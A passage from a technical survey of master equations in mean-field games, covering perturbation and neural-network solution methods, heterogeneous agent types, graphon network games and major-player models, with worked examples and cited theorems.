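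It does not close, because saving is not a linear function of wealth. Households near the borrowing limit consume more of an extra dollar than rich households, so a transfer from rich to poor leaves $K$ unchanged today but lowers it later. Krusell and Smith assumed that households ignore this effect and forecast the logarithm of $K$ with a linear rule, whose coefficients they fitted to simulations.

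The approximation works well in their model, but a fitted rule does not explain why. *When is aggregation enough?* (Bourany, 2025) projects the master equation onto a chosen list of moments, so the forecast for $K$ follows from adding up the households' own saving decisions, without a fitted rule. When the moments do not close, households still act on incomplete information. Solving again with more moments measures how much this matters.

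### Expanding around a steady state

Another approach keeps the whole distribution but considers only small changes in it. Bilal (2023), in *Solving Heterogeneous Agent Models with the Master Equation*, starts from a steady state $\bar g$, a distribution that would persist without aggregate shocks. If the population differs from it by a small amount $h$, then to first order

$$U(x,\bar g+h)\approx\bar U(x)+\int v(x,y)\,h(y)\,dy .$$

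The function $v(x,y)$ is the flat derivative of $U$ at the steady state. It gives the effect of an extra household at $y$ on the value of a household at $x$. Substituting the expansion into the master equation and keeping the terms that are linear in $h$ gives an equation of the form

$$r\,v(x,y)=D(x,y)+\mathcal L_xv(x,y)+\mathcal L_yv(x,y)+\int v(x,z)\,\mathcal G(z,y)\,dz,$$

where $r$ is the discount rate. The four terms on the right have these meanings:

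- $D$ is the immediate effect of the extra household on wages and interest rates, and so on the utility of the household at $x$.
- $\mathcal L_x$ follows the household at $x$ as its wealth and employment change in the usual way.
- $\mathcal L_y$ follows the extra household in the same way.
- $\mathcal G$ is the change in everyone else's saving. It depends on $v$, so this term is quadratic.

The unknown has twice as many variables as a household's own state, instead of infinitely many.

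One can recognise each term in a linear-quadratic game. Take one dimension, with dynamics $dX=(AX+\bar A\bar m+\alpha)\,dt$ plus noise and running cost $\tfrac12[\alpha^2+Qx^2+\bar Q(x-S\bar m)^2]$. If the steady-state mean is zero, then $v(x,y)=\Sigma xy$. The equation becomes

$$r\Sigma=(P\bar A-\bar QS)+(A-P)\Sigma+(A-P)\Sigma+(\bar A-\Sigma)\Sigma,$$

with the four terms in the same order. This is the stationary form of the earlier Riccati equation for $\Sigma$, with discounting. In this game, the expansion gives the players' behaviour exactly, because $D_xU=Px+\Sigma\bar m$ is linear in the mean. It misses only the term $\tfrac12\Gamma\bar m^2$ in their value, which a second-order expansion includes.

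On a grid, Bilal's equation becomes a matrix equation that standard routines solve by iteration, typically in a tenth of a second for the Krusell-Smith model. Earlier methods put the model on a grid first and linearised it afterwards, which made the result harder to interpret.

Aggregate shocks add a separate term to the first-order expansion and leave $v$ unchanged. The amount of aggregate risk has no effect at this order, so measuring the cost of that risk requires the second-order expansion. The unknown function in that expansion depends on three copies of a household's state, because it includes the effects of pairs of changes in the distribution. Bilal uses the second-order expansion to estimate that business cycles cost households an average of 2.3% of steady-state consumption, 23 times Robert Lucas's 1987 estimate. Some poor and unemployed households would gain more than 10% from eliminating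 the cycles.

A second application models migration between 381 American metropolitan areas. The first- and second-order responses of population and welfare are almost identical for productivity shocks of up to 30%. This suggests that the linear approximation is adequate for that model, but agreement between two expansions around the same point is weaker evidence than agreement with a global solution.

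Bhandari, Bourany and colleagues (2023), in *A Perturbational Approach for Approximating Heterogeneous Agent Models*, derive expansions of first, second and higher order for the random process that the distribution follows. The coefficients solve a small system of linear equations. At first order, the method is as fast and precise as the best existing methods.

### Training a network on the equation

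Global methods do not assume that the population stays close to a steady state. Gu, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Global Solutions to Master Equations for Continuous Time Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomic Models*, replace the distribution by a finite list of numbers and represent the value by a neural network that takes this list as an input. They compare three lists:

- The states of a finite number of agents. About 40 are enough for the Krusell-Smith model.
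- The masses at fixed grid points. The same model needs about 200 points, because the equation for the distribution contains derivatives that a coarse grid approximates badly.
- The coefficients of a few basis functions. Five are enough if they describe the changes in the distribution that die out most slowly.

In each round of training, the program draws random combinations of an agent's state, the aggregate shock and the distribution. At each of these points, it computes the residual, which is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the master equation. It then adjusts the network to reduce the average squared residual.

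No program can sample all distributions in 40 or 200 dimensions, so the choice of samples determines where the solution is reliable. Gu and colleagues draw some distributions with prescribed means, mix steady states for different productivity levels, and simulate the economy with the current network. For the finite-agent version, sampling distributions with prescribed means is enough. That version also handles large unexpected shocks, because its training does not depend on simulations of normal times.

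Neural networks sometimes converge to false solutions in which some derivatives are close to zero. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues penalise solutions with the wrong shape, such as those in which the marginal value of wealth rises with wealth. They also replace the hard borrowing limit with a gradual penalty because training with the hard limit was unreliable.

| Model | Representation | Mean squared residual |
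|---|---|---|
| Krusell-Smith | Agents | $3.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| Krusell-Smith | Grid | $9.6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Krusell-Smith | Basis functions | $8.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| The same without aggregate shocks | Agents | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| The same without aggregate shocks | Grid | $9.3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Firms that invest in capital | Agents | $7.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| Workers moving between 50 locations | Grid | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ |

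The best representation depends on the model. In the model with 50 locations, each local wage depends on the local population, so the 50 population shares are the natural choice. In the Krusell-Smith model, the grid is the hardest version to train, and its forecasts of capital are less accurate in extreme scenarios.

A small residual does not guarantee a small error in the solution. Without aggregate shocks, a conventional finite-difference method gives a precise solution for comparison. The grid version has a smaller residual than the finite-agent version but a larger mean squared error in consumption ($6.6\times10^{-5}$ compared with $4.8\times10^{-5}$). With aggregate shocks, Gu and colleagues have no exact benchmark, so they compare their simulations with those of another approximate method and find similar paths.

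In this form, the method also requires prices to be explicit functions of the distribution and the aggregate shock. The shock changes prices but does not directly move the agents' states, so the equation has no second derivative in $m$.

### What exact solutions can test

Games with explicit solutions can serve as the missing benchmark. In the interbank game, for example, common noise affects every bank directly, and the solution is exact for any number of banks. A programmer can compare a network's value, its gradient and its derivative in $m$ with the exact ones at any distribution, including ones far from the training sample.

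A network that uses only the distribution's mean would pass such a test. The emissions game with a one-sided penalty is a better test of whether a network uses more than the mean, since populations with the same mean can have different values. So is the investment game with a general utility function, where the holdings depend on the whole distribution.

Newer work extends both grid methods and networks. *Semi-Lagrangian Approximation of Master Equations with Individual Noise on Finite Graphs* (2026) concerns players who move between the nodes of a graph. A semi-Lagrangian scheme computes the value at a grid point by following the motion for a short time and interpolating between the grid values near where it ends. The distribution here is a finite list of shares, so it needs no further approximation. But the number of nodes must stay small, because with ten nodes, a grid that measures shares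 in steps of 5% has about ten million points.

Operator learning trains a network to turn one function into another, such as a cost function into the corresponding value function. After training, solving a new game takes only one evaluation of the network. *A Measure-Consistent Operator Learning Method for Infinite-Dimensional Master Equations* (2026) applies it to the master equation, and *Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games* (2026) applies it to families of games. *Simultaneously Solving Infinitely Many LQ Mean Field Games In Hilbert Spaces* (2025) does so for linear-quadratic games with infinite-dimensional states. Each of those games can also be solved independently with Riccati equations, so one can measure the network's error against that solution.

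## Agents of different types

Lacker and Zariphopoulou study a game in which investors differ in risk tolerance, competitiveness and the stocks they trade. In a remark after their theorem on exponential utility, they offer $U=-e^{-(x-\theta\bar m)/\delta-\rho(T-t)}$ as the solution of the master equation. They do not try to make this claim precise because, in their view, it "has not yet been settled" what a master equation should be when agents differ in type.

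The parameters $\delta$, $\theta$ and $\rho$ vary from one investor to another, so $U$ needs the investor's type as a further argument. Choosing a replacement for $m$ is harder than adding this argument. When agents are identical, $m$ is the distribution of their states, but if there are several types, that distribution gives the number of investors at each level of wealth without giving their types.

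### Why the distribution of states is not enough

Suppose that half of the players are followers and the other half are stayers. A follower's cost is $\tfrac12a^2$ per unit of time for moving at velocity $a$, plus $\tfrac12(X_T-\bar m_T)^2$ at the end, where $\bar m_T$ is the average final position of the whole population. Stayers have no final cost, so they never move. There is no noise, and one unit of time is left. Let $\bar m_1$ and $\bar m_2$ be the current average positions of the followers and the stayers, respectively.

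A follower at $x$ who expects the final average $c$ moves to the midpoint $(x+c)/2$, at a total cost of $(x-c)^2/4$. The followers' average therefore ends at $(\bar m_1+c)/2$, while the stayers' average remains $\bar m_2$. In equilibrium

$$c=\frac12\left[\frac{\bar m_1+c}2+\bar m_2\right],\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\tfrac13\bar m_1+\tfrac23\bar m_2,$$

and the value to a follower is

$$U=\tfrac14\Big(x-\tfrac13\bar m_1-\tfrac23\bar m_2\Big)^2 .$$

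If all the followers are at $1$ and all the stayers are at $-1$, the final average is $-1/3$ and a follower at $x=1$ has a cost of $0.444$. If the two groups swap places, half of the population is still at $1$ and half at $-1$, but the final average is $+1/3$ and the cost for a follower at $x=1$ falls to $0.111$. The cost therefore depends on more than the time, the player's position and type, and the distribution of positions.

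The transport term in the master equation depends on the velocity of the players at each position $y$. Followers and stayers at the same $y$ have different velocities, and the distribution of positions does not determine the proportion of each type there. If type and position are independent at the start, the proportions are initially the same at every $y$, but they do not stay that way. The followers gather around the average while the stayers remain spread out, so most of the players far from the average are soon stayers.

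$U$ must depend on the joint distribution of type and state, which gives the share of the population with each combination of the two. Its derivative with respect to the distribution therefore depends on type as well. Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the population to the right by $h$ raises the final average by $\tfrac43\varepsilon h$ if they are stayers, but by $\tfrac23\varepsilon h$ if they are followers, because followers later undo half of the move.

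### Why the exponential formula survives

With exponential utility, an investor's equilibrium holding $\pi^*$ depends on the investor's type but not on their wealth. Average wealth therefore follows

$$d\bar m_t=\mathbb E[\mu\pi^*]\,dt+\mathbb E[\sigma\pi^*]\,dW_t,$$

where the expectations are averages over types. If two investors of different types exchanged their wealth, neither average would change. Today's mean wealth and the fixed distribution of types are enough to predict the later behaviour of the mean, which is all that the investors care about.

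For example, suppose all investors trade a single stock with $\mu=0.08$ and $\sigma=0.2$, and all have $\theta=0.5$. If half are cautious, with $\delta=1$, and half are bold, with $\delta=3$, the cautious investors hold 6 in the stock and the bold investors hold 10. The average holding is 8, so average wealth changes as if everyone held 8, regardless of which group is richer. Subtracting $\theta$ times this average leaves net positions of 2 and 6, which are what the two types would hold without competition.

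With the corrected $\rho$, the formula therefore holds once $U$ takes the investor's type as an argument and the distribution of types is treated as part of the model. The power-utility solution holds in the same way. The fraction of wealth each investor puts into the stock depends only on type, so the growth rate of the geometric mean also doesn't depend on which investors are rich.

For general utility functions, holdings depend on wealth, and swapping wealth between types changes the average holding. With a single stock and the linear comparison $\theta\bar m_T$, hedging still makes the value a function of the mean. When investors trade individual stocks, they cannot hedge the others' average this way, so a solution would generally need the joint distribution.

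### One distribution for each type

With finitely many types, the population can be described by a list $m=(m_1,\dots,m_K)$, with one distribution per type. Each type has its own value function $U^k(t,x,m)$. Without common noise, the derivation used for identical agents gives $K$ coupled equations:

$$\begin{aligned}&-\partial_tU^k-\Delta_xU^k+H^k(x,D_xU^k)-\sum_j\int\mathrm{div}_yD_{m_j}U^k\,dm_j(y)\\&\quad+\sum_j\int D_{m_j}U^k\cdot D_pH^j\big(y,D_xU^j(t,y,m)\big)\,dm_j(y)=F^k(x,m),\end{aligned}$$

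with $U^k(T,x,m)=G^k(x,m)$. Here $D_{m_j}$ is the Lions derivative in $m_j$ with the other distributions held fixed. The equations are coupled because the players of type $j$ move according to the gradient of $U^j$. The shares of the types enter through the costs.

For the followers and stayers, remove the noise terms and let $r$ be the time left. The solution is $U^2=0$ for the stayers and

$$U^1=\frac1{2(1+r)}\left(x-\frac{\bar m_1+(1+r)\,\bar m_2}{2+r}\right)^2$$

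for the followers. The stayers' average has more weight than the followers' when more time is left, because the followers then have longer to adjust.

Bensoussan, Huang and Laurière (2018), in *Mean Field Control and Mean Field Game Models with Several Populations*, study two populations whose members either compete or cooperate. Their derivations are formal and assume that each population has a square-integrable density. For the game in which every individual competes, they give the mean-field system, which has two value functions and two densities. They remark that a master equation would lead to the same system, but leave out the details.

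Master equations can also be written for populations whose members cooperate. If a single planner controls both groups, the planner has one value $V(t,m_1,m_2)$, and the two unknowns are its flat derivatives in $m_1$ and $m_2$. If each group is a coalition with its own planner, master equations are generally unavoidable, because a coalition is large enough to change the overall distribution and its rival may react to that change. The first planner therefore needs to know how the rival's rule varies with $m_1$. Solving for one path of distributions gives the rule along that path, but not its derivative in other directions.

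Bensoussan and colleagues show that six partial differential equations for the path do not determine this derivative. Four master equations, two for each coalition, form a complete system. In each pair, one equation gives the effect on the coalition's total cost of adding a person to its own group, and the other gives the effect of adding a person to the rival group. If the coalitions must use rules that depend only on time and a member's own position, the derivative is zero and standard partial differential equations are enough.

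A model of crowd motion by Aimé Lachapelle and Marie-Therese Wolfram makes the differences concrete. A person in group 1 at $x$ pays $\tfrac12|a|^2$ for moving and $m_1(x)+c\,m_2(x)$ for crowding, and the costs in group 2 mirror these. The right-hand side of the value equation for group 1 depends on who makes the decisions:

| Who decides | Crowding term for group 1 |
|---|---|
| Each individual | $m_1+c\,m_2$ |
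| One planner per group, using rules based on position | $2m_1+c\,m_2$ |
| One planner for both groups | $2m_1+2c\,m_2$ |

A planner for one group accounts for the crowding that each member causes for the rest of that group. A planner for both groups also accounts for the crowding that each member causes for the other group.

### The joint distribution of type and state

A list of distributions becomes awkward when types are continuous, for example when risk tolerance can be any positive number. Lacker and Zariphopoulou instead give the representative agent a random type at time zero, drawn from the population's distribution of types. This works as easily for infinitely many types as for two. They note that the method is standard in one-shot games but had rarely been used in dynamic mean-field games.

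Let $\ell$ be a type and $\mathbf m$ the joint distribution of type and state. The coupled equations then become one equation for $U(t,\ell,x,\mathbf m)$:

$$\begin{aligned}&-\partial_tU-\Delta_xU+H(x,D_xU)-\int\mathrm{div}_yD_{\mathbf m}U(t,\ell,x,\mathbf m,\ell',y)\,d\mathbf m(\ell',y)\\&\quad+\int D_{\mathbf m}U(t,\ell,x,\mathbf m,\ell',y)\cdot D_pH\big(y,D_xU(t,\ell',y,\mathbf m)\big)\,d\mathbf m(\ell',y)=F(\ell,x,\mathbf m).\end{aligned}$$

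The final condition is $U=G(\ell,x,\mathbf m)$. The derivative $D_{\mathbf m}U$ is the gradient in $y$ of the flat derivative. The gradient in the transport term is the one for type $\ell'$, the type of the players who are moving. No derivative in $\ell$ or $\ell'$ appears, because players do not change type.

Since the shares of the types are fixed, $\mathbf m$ can change only by rearranging players within each type. The flat derivative is therefore determined only up to an added function of $\ell'$. Taking the gradient in $y$ removes this ambiguity, as it removed the constant for identical agents.

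Di Fabio, in *The master equation and the convergence problems in mean field games*, a thesis supervised by Pierre Cardaliaguet and Marco Cirant, gives an existence and uniqueness theorem for this equation over any horizon. It has four main assumptions:

1. The types form a compact metric space and have a fixed distribution $\rho$.
2. All types share one Hamiltonian, which is smooth, convex in $p$ and globally Lipschitz. They differ only in $F$ and $G$.
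3. $F$ and $G$ are smooth in the positions and have two flat derivatives, with the same bounds for every type.
4. $F$ and $G$ satisfy a version of Lasry-Lions monotonicity that adds up over the types. With $m^\ell$ the distribution of states within type $\ell$, the condition on $F$ is

$$\int\!\!\int\big(F(\ell,x,\mathbf m)-F(\ell,x,\mathbf m')\big)\,d(m^\ell-m'^{\,\ell})(x)\,d\rho(\ell)\ \ge0 .$$

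The theorem does not require continuity in the type, so the solution is smooth in $t$, $x$ and $y$ but may jump from one type to the next. There is no common noise. The monotonicity condition concerns a single mix of types $\rho$, so the construction defines $U$ only for populations with that mix. It cannot, for example, give the value after some players leave and others of a different type arrive.

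The monotonicity condition is restrictive, because it can fail when one type ignores the other, even if the equilibrium is unique. Suppose there are two equally large groups on a line, with final cost $x\,\bar m_2$ in group 1 and zero in group 2. Group 2 stays put whatever group 1 does, so there is exactly one equilibrium, but the integral for $G$ equals $\tfrac12(\bar m_1-\bar m_1')(\bar m_2-\bar m_2')$, which can be negative. If group 2 instead has final cost $-x\,\bar m_1$, it follows group 1 while group 1 avoids it. The contributions of the two groups then cancel, and the condition holds.

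It fails for a good reason when each group chases the other. Suppose that the final costs are $-x\,\bar m_2$ and $-x\,\bar m_1$, and that moving costs $\tfrac12a^2$. With $r$ units of time left, the final averages satisfy

$$\bar m_{1,T}=\bar m_1+r\,\bar m_{2,T},\qquad \bar m_{2,T}=\bar m_2+r\,\bar m_{1,T}.$$

At $r=1$ these equations have no solution unless $\bar m_1+\bar m_2=0$. The game breaks down even though nobody is attracted to their own group.

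### Type as a state that never moves

A player's type $\ell$ can also be treated as part of the state. The state is then the pair $(\ell,X_t)$, where $\ell$ never changes, and all players formally have the same costs and dynamics. Lacker and Soret (2022) do this in *A Label-State Formulation of Stochastic Graphon Games and Approximate Equilibria* for games on networks, where a player's type, or label, determines who influences the player.

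A graphon is the limit of a sequence of large, dense networks. It is a function $W(\ell,\ell')$ that gives the strength of the connection between labels $\ell$ and $\ell'$, where the labels are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A player with label $\ell$ responds to the weighted distribution

$$\int_0^1W(\ell,\ell')\,m^{\ell'}\,d\ell' .$$

If there are two communities, for instance, $W$ takes one value when two labels are in the same community and a lower value when they are in different ones.

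Lacker and Soret obtain one Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation and one Fokker-Planck equation, with the label as an extra variable. Applying the usual master equation to the state $(\ell,x)$ gives the joint-distribution equation above, though they do not write a master equation themselves. They warn that recasting a network game in this way "does not significantly simplify its analysis". The costs may jump as the label varies, as they do between communities, and no noise acts on the label. The finite game also takes place on an actual network, which differs from its limit $W$.

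With Lasry-Lions monotonicity, noise is needed to prevent kinks in the value function only in directions in which players can move. Players cannot move between labels, and the equation contains no derivatives in the label, so the label needs no noise and $U$ can jump between labels without causing problems. Lacker and Soret note that checking that a solution of their system is optimal requires one derivative in time and two in $x$, but none in the label. However, the standard existence theorems do not apply as stated, because they assume noise in every direction or costs that are smooth in the whole state.

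Regularity in the population variable $\mathbf m$ needs more care. Moving a player from label $0.499$ to label $0.501$ is a small change in the Wasserstein distance for pairs $(\ell,x)$, but if the boundary between two communities is at $0.5$, it changes which players that player influences. Fixing the distribution of labels avoids this problem. Lacker and Soret prove that the weighted distribution then depends continuously on $\mathbf m$ for almost every $\ell$, even if $W$ has jumps.

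A $U$ defined only for uniformly distributed labels cannot be evaluated at the empirical distribution of $N$ players, because their labels are $N$ separate points. Comparing the finite game with the limit therefore requires spreading each player's label over an interval of length $1/N$.

### A network game with an explicit solution

A version of the earlier breakdown example shows both points. Without noise, let moving cost $\tfrac12a^2$ and let the final cost of a player with label $\ell$ be

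$$\frac12\Big(X_T-s\int_0^1W(\ell,\ell')\,\bar m^{\ell'}_T\,d\ell'\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar m^{\ell'}_T$ is the average final position at label $\ell'$. Write $\mathcal W$ for the operation that turns a function $f(\ell')$ into $\int W(\ell,\ell')f(\ell')\,d\ell'$, and let $\bar m$ and $\bar m_T$ be the current and final averages as functions of the label. With $r$ units of time left, the equilibrium condition is

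$$\big[(1+r)I-rs\,\mathcal W\big]\,\bar m_T=\bar m,$$

and the solution of the master equation is

$$U=\frac{\big(x-s\,(\mathcal W\bar m_T)(\ell)\big)^2}{2(1+r)} .$$

This $U$ jumps wherever $\mathcal W\bar m_T$ does, yet every derivative in the equation exists. It depends on the joint distribution through one average for each label, which is an infinite amount of information unless $W$ has a simple form. The inverse of the bracket can be written as a series:

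$$\bar m_T=\frac1{1+r}\sum_{n=0}^\infty\left(\frac{rs}{1+r}\right)^n\mathcal W^n\,\bar m .$$

The $n=1$ term is the influence of direct neighbours, the $n=2$ term is that of neighbours' neighbours, and so on. For symmetric $W$ and $s>0$, the series converges for every $\bar m$ as long as $(s\lambda-1)\,r<1$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal W$. If everyone is equally connected, with $W=1$, then $\lambda=1$ and this reduces to the earlier condition $(s-1)\,r<1$.

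The distribution of the connections matters as well as their number. Suppose half of the players form a core with $W=4$ between its members and $W=0$ everywhere else. The average connection is still 1, but $\lambda=2$. With $s=1$, the evenly connected game has a solution for every horizon, while the game with a core breaks down at $r=1$. The members of the core aim for twice their own average, as players did in the earlier example with $s=2$.

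Lacker and Soret also solve a linear-quadratic network model in terms of a measure of each label's centrality. In their general theorem, they prove that an equilibrium exists for every nonnegative, integrable $W$, assuming bounded, continuous costs, noise in every direction of $x$, and a law of motion that the other players do not affect. The equilibrium is unique if the costs are also separable and monotone and each player has only one optimal strategy.

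If $\int W(\ell,\ell')\,d\ell'=1$ for every label, all players have the same total connection weight. Lacker and Soret show that the ordinary mean-field equilibrium is then also an equilibrium of the network game if labels and initial states are independent. This does not simplify the master equation, which must also cover initial distributions in which labels and states are dependent. For example, if $W=2$ within each of two equal communities and $W=0$ between them, players interact only with their own community. While both communities have the same distribution, a player's community does not affect their costs. Once one community shifts to the right, its members face different costs from everyone else.

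For finite networks, Lacker and Soret assume that the total connection between two groups of players approaches the value given by $W$, uniformly over all pairs of groups. Players who use the limiting rule are then close to equilibrium on average, though a vanishing fraction of them may gain a lot by deviating. If the connection strengths are exactly $W(\ell_i,\ell_j)$ for randomly drawn labels and $W$ is bounded, the largest gain any player can get by deviating also tends to zero. They do not address whether the exact equilibria of the finite games converge.

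All of this concerns networks in which the typical number of neighbours grows with the population. If everyone has only a few neighbours, each neighbour has a noticeable effect, and averaging over them does not remove their individual noise. Different sparse networks can therefore have very different limits.

### A family of distributions

*Heterogeneous Mean Field Games and Local Well-posedness* (Qiao, 2025) describes the population by a family of distributions $(m^\ell)$, one for each type $\ell$ between 0 and 1. Costs, dynamics and noise can vary with the type and depend on the whole family. Several graphon game models are special cases.

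The family contains the same information as a joint distribution with uniform types, except that the joint distribution leaves $m^\ell$ undetermined for a negligible set of types. The two descriptions differ in which populations count as close. Qiao measures the distance between two families by comparing them type by type:

$$d(m,m')=\int_0^1W_1\big(m^\ell,m'^{\,\ell}\big)\,d\ell,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance with the cost of moving mass proportional to distance. Divide the types into $2n$ equal intervals and put the players in alternate intervals at $+1$ and $-1$. As $n$ grows, the joint distribution approaches one in which half of the players of every type are at $+1$ and half at $-1$. In the type-by-type distance, the population stays at distance 1 from that limit for every $n$.

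Fewer sequences of populations converge in this distance, which makes existence proofs based on compactness harder. Lacker and Soret give this as one reason for preferring the joint distribution. Qiao instead uses a contraction argument, which needs a complete space but not compactness.

A family also requires a separate Brownian motion for every type. In the usual construction, a continuum of independent Brownian motions is too irregular as a function of the type to integrate. Qiao uses an enlarged probability space, called a Fubini extension, in which the integral exists and the independent shocks average to exactly zero. The joint distribution avoids this difficulty because it describes one randomly chosen player, but its results then hold for almost every type, not necessarily all.

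In Qiao's master equation, players maximise a payoff, the state is one-dimensional, and the noise has size $\sigma$:

$$\begin{aligned}&\partial_tU+H(\ell,t,x,\partial_xU,m)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\partial^2_{xx}U\\&\quad+\int_0^1\!\!\int\Big[\partial_y\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(\ell',y)\;\partial_pH\big(\ell',t,y,\partial_xU(\ell',t,y,m),m\big)+\tfrac12\sigma(\ell',t,y,m)^2\,\partial^2_{yy}\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(\ell',y)\Big]dm^{\ell'}(y)\,d\ell'=0 .\end{aligned}$$

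Apart from the sign convention and the more general dynamics, this is the joint-distribution equation again.

The "local well-posedness" in the paper's title refers to the forward-backward stochastic system for the players' states and values. Qiao proves that this system has a unique solution over a short horizon, so the game has a unique equilibrium over that horizon. In a finite game with many types and many players of each type, players who use the limiting strategies are close to equilibrium. Qiao also proves that if the master equation has a classical solution $U$, then the forward-backward system has a unique solution and $U$ links its forward and backward halves. The theorem does not give the converse, and Qiao leaves the existence of a classical solution over long horizons to future work.

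None of these theorems covers the investment game behind Lacker and Zariphopoulou's remark. In that game, the stocks share a common noise, and investors choose how much of it to take on. Di Fabio, Lacker and Soret, and Qiao all assume that each player has independent noise and does not control its size. The exponential formula is therefore an explicit solution in a setting where these works provide no general existence result.

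### One large player among many small ones

A central bank or a dominant firm is a type with a single member. It has no weight in the distribution of the population, but everyone reacts to it. Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta (2021), in *Splitting methods and short time existence for the master equations*, study a game of this kind with one major player in state $x_0$. The population variables are $x_0$ and the distribution $m$ of the small players. There are two unknowns, the major player's value $U^0(t,x_0,m)$ and a small player's value $U(t,x_0,x,m)$, which satisfy

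$$\begin{aligned}&-\partial_tU^0-\Delta_{x_0}U^0+H^0(x_0,D_{x_0}U^0,m)-\int\mathrm{div}_yD_mU^0\,dm(y)+\int D_mU^0\cdot b(y)\,dm(y)=0,\\&-\partial_tU-\Delta_xU-\Delta_{x_0}U+H(x_0,x,D_xU,m)+D_{x_0}U\cdot D_pH^0(x_0,D_{x_0}U^0,m)\\&\quad-\int\mathrm{div}_yD_mU\,dm(y)+\int D_mU\cdot b(y)\,dm(y)=0 .\end{aligned}$$

Here $b(y)=D_pH(x_0,y,D_xU(t,x_0,y,m),m)$, so a small player at $y$ moves with velocity $-b(y)$. The final conditions are $U^0=G^0(x_0,m)$ and $U=G(x_0,x,m)$.

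The major player's noise affects everybody, but the equations contain no second derivative in $m$ because the small players' independent shocks average out, so their distribution is not random once the path of $x_0$ is known. $x_0$ resembles the random parameter in Bertucci's treatment of common noise, except that a player with their own goals controls $x_0$.

A linear-quadratic example shows what this control changes. Without noise, let each small player have final cost $\tfrac12(X_T-X^0_T)^2$ and the major player $\tfrac12(X^0_T-\bar m_T)^2$, so both sides want to meet. Moving costs everyone $\tfrac12a^2$. Let the major player close the gap $x_0-\bar m$ at rate $h$ per unit of gap and the small players, on average, at rate $k$. As functions of the time left $r$, the two master equations give

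$$h'=-h^2-2hk,\qquad k'=-k^2-hk,\qquad h(0)=k(0)=1 .$$

With one unit of time left, $h\approx0.21$ and $k\approx0.37$. If the major player took the small players' path as given, the first equation would have $-hk$ instead of $-2hk$, and both rates would be $1/3$. The small players come closer when the major player stays further away, so the major player can leave more of the movement to them.

Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that the system has a unique classical solution over a short horizon, the first such result for continuous states. Lasry and Lions had proved existence for finitely many states. The proof divides time into short steps and alternates between two simpler problems. In one, $x_0$ is frozen while the small players' distribution evolves, and the problem can be solved by the method of characteristics. In the other, $x$ and $m$ are frozen, which leaves a pair of ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi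 equations in $x_0$. The solutions converge as the steps shrink because each step worsens the bounds on the derivatives by an amount at most proportional to its length.

Those bounds can still grow without limit as the horizon lengthens. Monotonicity prevents this in games with only identical small players, but no comparable condition was known for games with a major player when Cardaliaguet and colleagues wrote in 2021.
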